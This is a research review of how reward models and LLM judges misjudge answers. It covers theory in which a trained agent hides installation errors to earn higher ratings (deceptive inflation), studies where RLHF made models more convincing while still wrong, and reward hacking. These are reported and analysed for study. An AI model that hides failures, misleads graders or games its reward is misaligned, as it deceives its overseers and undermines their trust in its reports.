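Let G(s) be the true value of a sequence of events s. The evaluator sees only an observation O(s) and assigns it an apparent value G_obs(s), which is the average value of the sequences that could have produced it, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks each one is. The training algorithm assumes that the evaluator saw everything. Lang and colleagues show that, with unlimited comparisons and observations that contain no randomness, the algorithm learns G_obs instead of G, up to a constant. A policy's true performance J is its average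 G, but training maximizes J_obs, its average G_obs.

The gap between appearance and reality can take two forms:

- Overestimation error: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))
- Underestimation error: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

Lang and colleagues compare the trained policy with the truly best policy. They define deceptive inflation as a higher average overestimation error together with a higher J_obs. They define overjustification as a lower average underestimation error together with a lower J, which means that the policy reduces how much the evaluator underestimates its work, but does worse work as a result.

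The paper's main theorem is that if no truly optimal policy looks as good as the best-looking policy, the trained policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof uses the fact that, for any policy, average overestimation minus average underestimation equals J_obs − J. The trained policy looks better than the optimal one (higher J_obs) but performs worse (lower J), so its J_obs − J is larger. It must therefore have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

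In one of their examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The agent can add code that hides error messages. If CUDA then fails to install, the log shows only that the drivers installed, just as it would if the agent had stopped after the drivers. Installing the drivers is worth 1 point, installing CUDA 10, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −6.

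Suppose CUDA has a 50% chance of installing, and an evaluator who sees no message about it thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent hid a failure. A visible failure brings the total to −4 and a hidden one to −5. But when the failure is hidden, the evaluator estimates the total at −2, the average of −5 and the 1 point for stopping after the drivers.

| Policy | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
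| Install both, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install both, hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 |

The policy learns to hide errors, which is called deceptive inflation. In this example, the policy would get more reward for showing errors than for hiding them only if the evaluator's suspicion exceeded 83%.

An evaluator that is too suspicious can also cause harm. If CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing, the best policy is to stop after installing the drivers. But an evaluator who is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure values stopping at −4.4. The same evaluator values attempting the installation in full view at −2.5, which is also its true value. The trained policy therefore makes an attempt that will probably fail, which is an example of overjustification.

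Neither definition requires the policy to intend to deceive anyone. Emmons, a co-author of the paper, says in Filan's podcast interview *33 - RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* that he and his co-authors deliberately avoided claims about an agent's internal reasoning. Trial and error is enough to produce the behavior if hiding failures earns better ratings.

Lang and colleagues also tested a training method that accounts for the evaluator's beliefs. In four simulated settings, standard training never found the best policy, while the modified method found it in three. The modified method failed in the installation example above, where a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The comparisons therefore determine only the average value of those two outcomes, so a learner could assign a very high value to success with errors hidden and still match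 every comparison. The researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck, because the comparisons left a similar ambiguity in that setting.

### When the gap is in knowledge instead

The invented example fits this framework if we treat the truth of an answer as the hidden part of the outcome. The reward model receives the whole answer but not whether it is true, and its "belief" is the 80% average from its training data. A false statement scores 0.6 when it is worth −1, an overestimate of 1.6. A true one scores 0.6 when it is worth 1, an underestimate of 0.4. On the 30% question, the average overestimate is 1.12 and the average underestimate is 0.12. Their difference, 1.0, is the gap between the answer's score of 0.6 and its true value of −0.4. Bluffing here is deceptive inflation, since hedging would be better and would involve no overestimate.

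After retraining, the policy hedges on answers it is 95% sure of. This meets the formal definition of overjustification, although the name doesn't fit very well. The policy gives a less useful answer to avoid an unfairly low score.

Lang and colleagues also have a result that resembles retraining on fresh answers. If the evaluator knows exactly which policy produced the behavior and reasons perfectly about it, J_obs equals J even if the evaluator sees none of the behavior, because it can work out how well the policy does on average. But to choose the best policy this way, the evaluator would have to redo the estimate for every policy under consideration. A reward model stays fixed while the policy changes, so its estimate of the average goes out of date.

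A gap in knowledge requires a different fix from a gap in observation. Showing an evaluator the full log removes an observation gap, but a reward model with a knowledge gap has already seen the full answer and needs the missing fact, either in its weights or in something like a reference document. Both gaps can occur when evaluating agents. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) points out that inspecting an agent's actions takes more effort as tasks grow more complex, so evaluators rely on partial evidence. Even with a complete record, a reward model might lack the knowledge to spot the wrong command.

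The error can also come from a different source. In the analysis by Lang and colleagues, the evaluator's judgments are wrong and the training algorithm learns them accurately. With a knowledge mismatch, the labelers may be right, but the reward model can't learn the distinction they made. Hiring better-informed labelers would fix wrong labels but do little for a reward model that still can't distinguish true unfamiliar claims from false ones.

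The outcome is harder to predict in the reverse case, where labelers lack a fact that the reward model has. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) explains that standard RLHF loses its theoretical guarantee when it treats an evaluator's mistaken beliefs as accurate. It connects this problem to weak-to-strong generalization, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker supervisor's labels, in the hope that the stronger model's own tendencies will lead it to the intended goal despite the supervisor's errors. A reward model might likewise learn to reward truth from imperfect labels, but it could also learn to reward whatever convinced the labelers.

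## Is there evidence that a grader's ignorance causes hallucination?

For a grader's ignorance to cause hallucination, the grader has to misjudge answers because it lacks the facts, and training on its scores has to make the policy state more falsehoods. There is strong evidence for the first condition. The evidence for the second is weaker, because the most relevant experiment changed a reward model's training data rather than its knowledge.

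Most tests of graders use LLM judges, which are general-purpose language models prompted to grade answers. A judge can usually write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, while a typical reward model scores an answer in a single pass. If a judge can't recall a fact even after reasoning, a reward model built from the same checkpoint probably can't use it either. But the size of the effect may differ between judges and reward models.

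### Grading a question without knowing the answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges can grade questions that they can't answer. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three annotators marked each of the 1,200 responses. Five of these models then acted as judges, so the researchers could compare each judge's grading on questions it had got right and wrong.

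In one version of the test, judges chose between a correct and an incorrect response. The table shows their agreement with the annotators as Cohen's κ, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Judge | Questions it got right, no reference | Questions it got wrong, no reference | Questions it got wrong, its own answer as reference | Questions it got wrong, expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
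| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Questions that a judge gets wrong tend to be harder, so they might also be harder to grade for reasons unrelated to the missing answer. Giving the judge an expert reference helps to rule this out, because the questions and responses stay the same. With a reference, GPT-4o's agreement with the annotators on the questions it had got wrong rose from 0.30 to 0.83, so its main problem was not knowing the answer. Some of the gain may come from the setup, though, because the annotators were told to treat the same references as correct, so the judge was given the answers they had graded against.

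A judge can also know the relevant facts and still get a question wrong. One question, for example, is how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts under IFRS 16, an accounting standard. A judge could get this wrong because it doesn't know the rule for low-value leases or because it makes an arithmetic mistake, and the results don't show which.

A correct reference can matter more than a stronger judge. Krumdick and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 7B with expert references could grade better than GPT-4o without them. Whether a person had written the reference mattered less than whether it was correct. On the questions GPT-4o answered correctly, the judges' agreement with annotators was 0.69 with an expert's reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's own verified answer and 0.46 with no reference. It fell to 0.21 with a reference the researchers had edited to be wrong.

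This is a problem for graders that work out their own answer and compare responses with it. When GPT-4o did this on questions it had got wrong, its agreement fell from 0.30 to 0.16. Generative reward models that reason before scoring may have the same problem. Judges also accepted incorrect responses more often when they had written them themselves, especially if they had no reference answer or only their own.

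Newer models still benefit from references. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports that on school and textbook physics questions, seeing the official solution reduced GPT-5.2's average grading error from 13.1% to 8.3% of the available marks, and Claude's from 12.0% to 6.5%. When shown a deliberately false solution, the judges sometimes gave almost no marks to a correct answer because it differed from the reference.

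A more capable judge may not compensate for missing information either. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, compared three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 or more. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone, where chance is 0.5. On a set of claims with source documents, the judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 when they couldn't see the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 when they could.

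In one of their examples, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system had retrieved passages that gave a price range, but it answered that the passages didn't allow an estimate. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong in three separate runs, but it flagged the error once it saw the passages. An uninformed grader can therefore miss unwarranted hedging as well as overconfident claims.

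The judge in this example hadn't seen a document that the system had, so the gap was in what it observed rather than in its stored knowledge. Most facts about house prices in a retrieved passage aren't in any model's weights, so a stronger judge had little chance of knowing them. A larger model would help more on questions about widely known facts.

### Uninformed judges are often too generous

Judges seem to lean toward accepting false answers, which poor agreement alone wouldn't show, since their errors could be random. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) found, in experiments covering three languages, that judges tended to give wrong answers too much credit when they had no reference answer. Adding one reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and the changes generally agreed with human judgments on a subset that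 people also graded. *SLMJury* (2026) reports a similar but milder pattern among small models. For the three best judges it tested, about 60–65% of errors were wrong answers marked as correct.

Graders also approve wrong answers for reasons other than missing facts. In AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, 14 models judged feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students. They recognized over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. High-school Python is well within these models' knowledge, so a general tendency to approve probably explains more of this result than ignorance does.

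Judges can also be too strict when their reference is incomplete. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, checked a judge that compared answers with a list of accepted ones. Among 624 answers, it wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the list left out a correct answer. A judge without a list has to rely on how plausible an answer looks, as a standard reward model does when it lacks a fact. This carries a greater risk of hallucination than treating any difference from a list as an error.

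### Stored knowledge can override a reference

Supplying a reference helps only if the grader uses it. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 judges did so on four sets of factual questions. It replaced each correct reference with a wrong one, then had the judge grade two answers, one matching the wrong reference and one matching the original. A judge that followed the wrong reference would score 100%, one that ignored it and relied on the true answer would score 0%, and one that rejected both answers would score 50%.

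These results are for science questions where the wrong reference was a random answer of the same type, such as a different person's name.

| Judge | Accuracy with the original reference | Accuracy with the wrong reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

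GPT-5, the strongest judge in the test, lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets, so it largely followed its instructions. Size alone didn't make judges follow instructions better, and some larger models did worse than smaller ones from the same family.

Lee and colleagues attribute the failures to the judges' stored knowledge. The drop was larger when the wrong reference named a famous person than when it named an obscure one. It almost disappeared when the wrong reference was the judge's own mistaken answer.

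The test measures whether a judge follows the reference, so a judge failed if it rejected an answer that matched a false reference, even though the answer was wrong. These failures are partly encouraging for reward models because they show that graders draw on stored facts even when instructed to follow the reference. The dangerous case is the reverse, where the reference is correct and the grader's stored belief is false. The results from Krumdick and colleagues suggest that judges usually follow the correct reference in that case, though a judge can get a question wrong without having a firm false belief about it.

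### Reward models favor stated confidence

Krumdick and colleagues also tested five reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench, a standard benchmark. They counted the higher-scoring response as each model's choice. Some reward models did about as well as simple measures of how many words a response shared with the expert's answer. The comparison is harsh because only the word-overlap measures had access to that answer, but a policy in training would also be scored by a reward model that lacked it. A standard reward model can't answer the questions, so the researchers couldn't sort its errors by whether it had the relevant knowledge.

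Bluffing also depends on the grader preferring confident answers. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested reward models for this preference by attaching statements of high or low confidence to answers. The reward models tended to score the high-confidence version higher, whether the answer was good or bad.

They then modified the training in two ways. One trained the reward model to prefer high stated confidence on good answers and low stated confidence on bad ones. The other adjusted the scores during PPO according to how each answer's score compared with a running average of earlier rewards. Both made the policy's stated confidence match its accuracy more closely than standard PPO did, without much loss in general performance. Because changing the reward changed the policy's behavior, this supports the claim that the policy picks up a reward model's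 bias toward high stated confidence.

It doesn't show that ignorance causes the preference for confident text. A reward model with full knowledge of the answers could still have learned from its training comparisons that confident text usually wins. Stated confidence is also narrower than hallucination. A policy that starts writing "confidence: 9 out of 10" after a wrong answer has become worse calibrated, but the answer itself may be unchanged.

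### Acting on feedback from an uninformed judge

Kumar and colleagues tested what happens when a system revises its answers using a grader's feedback. This shows whether a grader's mistakes can make answers worse, although it isn't training, because the system's weights don't change.

On an instruction-following task, the system's first drafts satisfied 84% of the constraints. After it revised them using feedback from a judge that couldn't see the task, this fell to 70%, and each further round made it worse. When the researchers told the system to revise without giving it any feedback, it reached 87%, and when they gave it an accurate list of its errors, it reached 90%.

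Hiding the whole task from a judge is an extreme condition. The question-answering version is closer to a knowledge mismatch, because the judge saw the question and lacked only the source material. The system again became less accurate. On arithmetic, the drop in accuracy was small enough that it could be noise.

A system that revises its work receives written criticism, and may replace a correct answer because the judge's criticism was mistaken. A policy in training receives only numerical scores, and random errors in those scores average out over thousands of answers. Such errors would therefore do less damage in training than in revision, but consistent errors, such as a preference for confident claims, would accumulate.

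### What a reward model predicts when it doesn't know

The closest test of the full argument is *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kang, Wallace and colleagues. They start from the idea that fine-tuning teaches a model a "blind guess" for inputs that require knowledge it lacks. The guess is the single response that gives the lowest loss across the unfamiliar examples in its training data. At test time, the model falls back on this guess for other unfamiliar inputs.

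They first showed this for models that answer questions, using Llama 2 7B. In one run on multiple-choice questions, the correct letters were spread evenly from A to D. In another, the correct letter for every unfamiliar question was B or C. Both models usually chose the right letter on familiar test questions. As questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even split across the four letters, while the second's approached half B and half C.

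The researchers then trained reward models to predict 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. They measured how unfamiliar a trivia question was by sampling 12 answers from the pretrained model and counting the wrong ones. In every reward model's training data, half of the answers to familiar questions were correct, but the answers to unfamiliar questions were all correct for one model and all incorrect for another.

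On familiar questions, the reward models could tell correct answers from incorrect ones. On unfamiliar questions, their scores for both true and false answers drifted toward 1 or 0, depending on the labels of the unfamiliar training examples. This happened even though every training label was accurate. The result supports the step in the earlier invented example where a reward model gives an average score to a claim it can't check.

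In the same study, Kang and colleagues trained policies with PPO on rewards of +2 for a correct answer and −3 for an incorrect one. When "I don't know" also earned −3, the policies increasingly guessed as questions became less familiar. When it earned 0, they increasingly abstained. These rewards came from an answer key, so an ignorant grader did not cause the guessing in the first case.

### How the reward model's blind guess affected the policy

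Kang and colleagues next trained policies to write short biographies and descriptions of film and book plots. They gave an answer +2 for each true fact and −3 for each false one. If a claim has probability q of being true, including it adds 2q − 3(1 − q) = 5q − 3 to the reward on average, so a policy should include only claims that are more than 60% likely to be true.

A reward model's blind guess can fall on either side of this threshold. Suppose the reward model treats every unfamiliar claim as 80% likely to be true. Each one adds 1 point to the score, so the policy gains by adding more of them. If the reward model treats them as 30% likely to be true, each one subtracts 1.5 points, so the policy gains by leaving them out.

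FActScore, an automated tool, identified the true facts by splitting each answer into claims and checking each claim against retrieved text. It was too slow and expensive to use throughout PPO, so the researchers trained reward models to imitate it. Each learned from 10,000 labeled examples per task. The models split an answer into claims, then predicted whether each was true.

The comparison was between two reward models that differed in who wrote the training answers:

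- **Standard reward model:** GPT-3.5 wrote the answers. It knew more than Llama 2 7B, so its answers included true claims that a reward model built on Llama 2 7B would have no way to verify. These claims had high labels, which taught the reward model to score unfamiliar claims highly.
- **Conservative reward model:** Llama 2 7B wrote the answers. When a subject was unfamiliar to it, its claims were usually false and had low labels, which taught the reward model to score unfamiliar claims low.

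On new answers from the supervised model, the standard reward model greatly overestimated the reward for unfamiliar subjects, and the conservative one didn't. The researchers then used each reward model to train a policy from the same starting point. The 2024 preprint of *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* gives the average share of facts that were true:

| Task | Supervised fine-tuning only | PPO with the standard reward model | PPO with the conservative reward model |
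|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Film and book plots | 45% | 54% | 80% |

The version published in 2025 plots the numbers of true and false facts instead of these averages, but it reaches the same conclusion. The policies trained with the two reward models stated about the same number of true facts, but the one trained with the conservative reward model stated far fewer false ones, so the improvement didn't come simply from saying less.

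For example, when asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early television puppet show, the supervised model described a small, yellow, furry dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The policy trained with the conservative reward model described a series of short films featuring puppets. That answer is still partly wrong, since the show was not a series of films, but much less of it is made up.

The study is relevant to Llama 2's argument. Kang and colleagues name Llama 2 7B as the base of the policies and the conservative reward model. They don't name the base of the standard reward model, but the design implies that it was the same. If so, sharing a base model with the policies didn't prevent the standard reward model from overestimating unfamiliar claims. The mismatch that mattered was between what the reward model knew and what the writer of its training answers knew, as in Schulman's account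 of supervised fine-tuning.

Shared lineage may still have helped the conservative reward model. The number of true facts didn't fall, even though the reward model's low scores could have taught the policy to withhold facts it knew, as in the earlier invented example. This is probably because claims unfamiliar to the reward model were also unfamiliar to the policy, so it lost few true facts by leaving them out.

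The results also don't show that an ignorant reward model makes a policy less truthful than it was before training. Training with the standard reward model still raised the share of true facts, by 6 points for biographies and 9 for plots, although the reward model's errors made the training less effective.

Three features of the experiment limit how much it can say about ignorance:

- **Knowledge stayed the same.** If both reward models had the same base, the experiment varied what they did with unfamiliar claims, not how many claims were unfamiliar.
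- **Writing style changed too.** The conservative reward model learned from answers by the policy's own base model, so they probably resembled the policy's answers more closely than GPT-3.5's did. Some of its advantage may come from avoiding drift. The trivia experiment, which controlled the labels directly, suggests that the blind guess explains at least part of it.
- **The same tool supplied the labels and the final measurements.** If FActScore wrongly accepts certain kinds of vague claims, the policies could have learned to write them, and the results would count this as an improvement.

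### When people are the graders

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied a similar problem with human graders in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave people a few minutes to judge models' answers to questions about long passages and their solutions to coding problems. After RLHF, people approved more of the models' work, but it was no more accurate. The share of incorrect outputs that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the coding problems. The models had become better at supporting wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and at writing faulty programs that were hard to check.

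A later reanalysis challenges the interpretation that the policy learned to exploit graders who couldn't see its errors. It argues that the training setup left out context the models needed, which made correct answers impossible to learn. If that is right, the models didn't give up accuracy to become more persuasive, because being more convincing was the only way they could earn a higher reward.

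Even if this criticism is correct, the increase in wrongly accepted answers would still hold, because it measures how people judged the outputs, not why the models produced them. It would still show that training can make falsehoods more convincing without making them less common. But the criticism would defeat the claim that RLHF taught the models to mislead people when they could have learned to be correct. The experiment would then provide little evidence about known errors or knowledge mismatch, because a model without the necessary context can't recognize its own answer as false.

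## Does it help if the reward model comes from the same family as the policy?

Starting the reward model close to the policy seems to help when developers train with PPO, but the results suggest that shared knowledge isn't the reason. The main evidence comes from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a benchmark for reward models and tested whether a high score on it predicts good results in actual use.

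### One policy, 17 reward models

The policy in their PPO experiments was Tulu 3 8B SFT. Tulu 3 is a family of open models that the Allen Institute for AI made by further training Meta's Llama 3.1, and "SFT" means the model has had supervised fine-tuning but no training on preferences. The researchers trained this policy with 17 reward models and averaged each result over nine tasks from the Tulu 3 evaluation suite. The policy scored 54.1 before PPO. A version of Tulu 3 8B trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model, scored 60.3.

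Nine of the reward models started from Tulu 3 checkpoints and learned from comparisons that covered the prompts used in PPO. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, but the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The match didn't have to be exact, since two of the nine started from the finished Tulu 3 8B model instead of the SFT version and did about as well as the rest.

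Three other reward models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's chat version of the model. They had the highest benchmark scores of the 17 but brought the policy only to 54.5, 55.8 and 56.4. A reward model that the researchers deliberately trained on flipped preferences scored just 42.0 on the benchmark and also brought the policy to 56.4.

Malik and colleagues also tested 113 reward models with best-of-N. Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 answers to each question from seven tests, including mathematics, coding and factual questions, and each reward model picked one. Here benchmark scores predicted average results well, with a correlation of 0.87. Among the reward models that the researchers had used in PPO, those built on Llama Instruct did better than all the others.

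The seven reward models below give the fairest comparison because they were all trained with the same learning rate and a single pass over the data. "Tulu" and "Skywork" are datasets of about 270,000 and 80,000 comparison pairs. The last two columns cover different tasks, so values can be compared only within a column.

| Starting checkpoint | Comparisons | Benchmark | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
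| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 59.1 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Both | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Both | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Both | 71.9 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

With the comparisons held fixed, starting the reward model from Llama Instruct lowered the policy's score by three to six points in PPO and raised it by one to three in best-of-N.

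### Missing knowledge doesn't fit the results

Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for RLHF should come from the same lineage as the policy. They use "lineage" narrowly. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both descend from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their later training, so all 17 reward models started from checkpoints with the same pretraining as the policy.

Missing knowledge could explain the drop only if Llama 3.1 8B Instruct lacked facts that Tulu 3 learned in fine-tuning, or if it had lost facts during Meta's later training. Results on the benchmark's factuality questions show no sign of either. When trained on the Tulu comparisons, the best reward model built on Llama Instruct got 75.4% of these questions right, and the best one built on Tulu 3 8B SFT got 74.3%. When trained on both sets of comparisons, the best models got 74.3% and 73.3%, respectively.

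A knowledge gap should also have shown up in best-of-N, where the candidate answers came from the same model that PPO started from. A reward model that couldn't recognize this model's false claims should have picked more of them, but the reward models built on Llama Instruct made better choices overall. Best-of-N is a weaker test because PPO can move the policy toward answers that would almost never appear among 16 samples, so a gap that affected only those answers could go unnoticed. But it's hard to see why Llama Instruct would have a gap limited to those answers.

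Neither average measures hallucination separately. The tests mix factual recall with skills such as mathematics and following instructions, so either average could hide a small effect on factual recall. In the best-of-N tests, PopQA, a set of factual questions, was one of two tasks whose results tracked the benchmark less closely than the others.

None of the 17 reward models in the experiments came from a family with different pretraining, such as Qwen or Gemma. That comparison matters most for the argument in the Llama 2 paper, because stored facts are more likely to differ there. Malik and colleagues used only reward models that shared the policy's tokenizer, because PPO is awkward to set up when the tokenizers differ.

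### Answers and prompts the reward model hasn't seen

If knowledge isn't the cause, the reward model may be scoring answers unlike those it was trained on. Malik and colleagues favor this kind of explanation and call the reward models built on Llama Instruct "off-policy". But the policy's original answers can't have been very different from the training data, because the Tulu comparisons include answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT. The reward models built on Llama Instruct also did well at picking among that model's answers in best-of-N. Any large difference would have to develop during PPO, as the policy's writing changes, perhaps partly because reward models give slightly higher scores to text from their own model family.

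A shared checkpoint doesn't prevent this problem either. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models from the same SFT checkpoint as the policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. They varied the share of training comparisons that used the policy's own answers rather than answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. A larger reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for human judgment and decided which answer in each pair was better. The table shows three of the five reward models.

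| Share of comparisons using the policy's answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |

The reward model in the bottom row was the best of the three on the dataset's answers and the worst on the policy's, even though it had inherited all of the policy's knowledge. Razin and colleagues found that reward models like this were poor at training policies and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the policy's score rises while the quality of its answers falls.

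Developers can try to keep the reward model up to date as the policy changes. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) feeds information from the policy into the reward model and updates it in small, repeated steps during training. This is meant to stop the policy from exploiting the reward model's weaknesses.

Prompts unfamiliar to the reward model also seem to hurt, but in a different pattern. In the RewardBench 2 experiments, two reward models started from Tulu 3 8B SFT but were trained only on the Skywork comparisons, while PPO used Tulu prompts. They brought the policy to 57.0 and 58.5, compared with about 60 for the matched reward models. Unlike the reward models built on Llama Instruct, they also did poorly in best-of-N. They may have been less accurate at scoring this policy's answers, since the Skywork data differs from the Tulu data in its answers as well as its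 prompts. That explanation doesn't fit the Llama Instruct results, because one of the affected reward models was trained only on the Tulu comparisons.

### Scores that are too close together

A reward model can also rank answers correctly and still train the policy poorly if its scores for the policy's answers are nearly equal. Best-of-N uses only the ranking, so it picks the best answer whether the top two scores are 0.51 and 0.50 or 0.9 and 0.1. PPO depends on the size of the gap, because it raises an answer's probability according to how far its score exceeds the average.

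Razin and colleagues measure this with reward variance, the average squared distance between an answer's score and the mean score, taken over answers the policy is likely to write. Let V be this variance for the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least

c · V^(−1/3)

where c depends on the size of the improvement, the drift penalty β, the length of the answers and the network itself. The bound holds for the true quality of the answers as well as for the reward model's score. It also holds however accurate the reward model is.

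Suppose a policy is equally likely to write "Volvo" and "BMW" when asked who makes the B58. If a reward model scores them 0.6 and 0.4, the reward variance is 0.01. If it scores them 0.51 and 0.49, the variance is 0.0001, a hundred times smaller, and the minimum training time is about 4.6 times as long. Because of the drift penalty, the size of the gap matters even if training runs to the end. With β at 0.05, the value Malik and colleagues used, a gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by about 55, while a gap of 0.02 multiplies them by only 1.5.

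Two further theorems apply to a simplified policy in which each answer has its own adjustable weight. The first is that a perfectly accurate reward model can improve the policy arbitrarily more slowly than one that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly. It is enough for the inaccurate model to give a very high score to one good answer that the policy sometimes writes. The second is that the best reward model depends on the policy. A reward model that gives one answer a high score and all others the same low score can quickly train a policy that sometimes writes that answer, but it gives almost no guidance to a policy that almost never does.

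Razin and colleagues tested the effect of small score gaps with Pythia as the policy. They treated ArmoRM's judgments as the truth, then shrank the gaps between its scores on half of the prompts without changing any rankings. The policy improved much more slowly with this modified model than with reward models that were right only about 60–66% of the time on its answers. In the first couple of passes through the data, an imperfect reward model could work better than unmodified ArmoRM. Accuracy still mattered over longer training, when the imperfect reward models' gains leveled off sooner and sometimes reversed.

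Low variance would explain why the reward models built on Llama Instruct did well in best-of-N and badly in PPO, but Malik and colleagues didn't report the variance of their reward models' scores on Tulu 3's answers. They did rerun PPO with a weaker drift penalty (β of 0.0325), which should partly make up for small gaps between scores. The disadvantage remained, but the change in β was too modest to rule out low variance as the explanation. Because they reported each run's best intermediate checkpoint, a figure of 54.5 could mean that the policy barely changed, as low variance predicts, or that it improved slightly and then got worse, as reward hacking predicts. Scoring a few thousand of Tulu 3's answers with each reward model would show whether the variances differ.

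A reward model's ignorance can itself produce low variance, because a model that can't tell "Volvo" from "BMW" scores them equally. But such a gap would also make the reward model worse at ranking, and the opposite happened with Llama Instruct.

### Policies and reward models from different families

Razin and colleagues ran the cross-family comparison that Malik and colleagues avoided. They used public reward models to train policies from two families, Llama 3.2 and Pythia. Two of the reward models came from the GRM series, one built on Gemma 2 2B and the other on Llama 3.2 3B. If shared pretraining helps, the Llama-based reward model should have an advantage with Llama policies but not with Pythia policies. The table shows how much ArmoRM's score for the policy's answers rose, in standard deviations of the scores before training.

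| Policy | Gemma-based reward model | Llama-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned by the researchers | 0.280 | 0.278 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.105 | 0.124 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned by the researchers | 0.248 | 0.272 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.096 | 0.099 |
| Pythia 1B, fine-tuned by the researchers | 0.176 | 0.148 |
| Pythia 2.8B, fine-tuned by the researchers | 0.140 | 0.167 |

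The Llama-based reward model led with three of the four Llama policies, and its average lead across all four was 0.011. With the Pythia policies, which are related to neither reward model, each reward model led by nearly 0.03 in one case. Any family advantage is therefore small compared with differences unrelated to family. The Llama-based reward model is also larger and more accurate on the UltraFeedback answers, and ArmoRM is itself built on Llama 3, so the small lead may not come from sharing a family with the policy.

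Gemma-based reward models didn't always have low variance with Llama policies, either. With every policy, another Gemma-based model, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest variance of the four reward models tested. Its own scores for the policies rose the most, but because it was the least accurate of the four, ArmoRM's scores didn't rise to match.

These results are evidence against a large general benefit from shared pretraining, but they are weak evidence about factual accuracy, because ArmoRM measures overall quality and may miss the same false claims that the other reward models miss. The policies were also small and trained only briefly. Testing the claim in the Llama 2 paper would require a similar experiment scored against an answer key, using questions where the Gemma and Llama models are known to differ in what they can recall.

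### What a reward model inherits from its starting checkpoint

The RewardBench 2 factuality questions give some idea of how much the starting checkpoint matters for recognizing errors. Each of the 475 questions has one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones, so random guessing scores 25%. For example, one inaccurate answer about the difference between Test and one-day cricket mentions a "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes. Some wrong answers came from models told to insert subtle errors, and others were ordinary mistakes. Reward models missed the ordinary mistakes more often, and these are presumably closer to what a policy produces in training.

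| Starting checkpoint | Tulu comparisons | Skywork comparisons | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 74.3% | 62.9% | 73.3% |
| Tulu 3 8B DPO | 72.6% | 63.2% | 75.2% |
| Tulu 3 8B, finished model | 72.4% | 60.2% | 76.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 75.4% | 62.5% | 74.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 69.1% | 60.6% | 74.7% |

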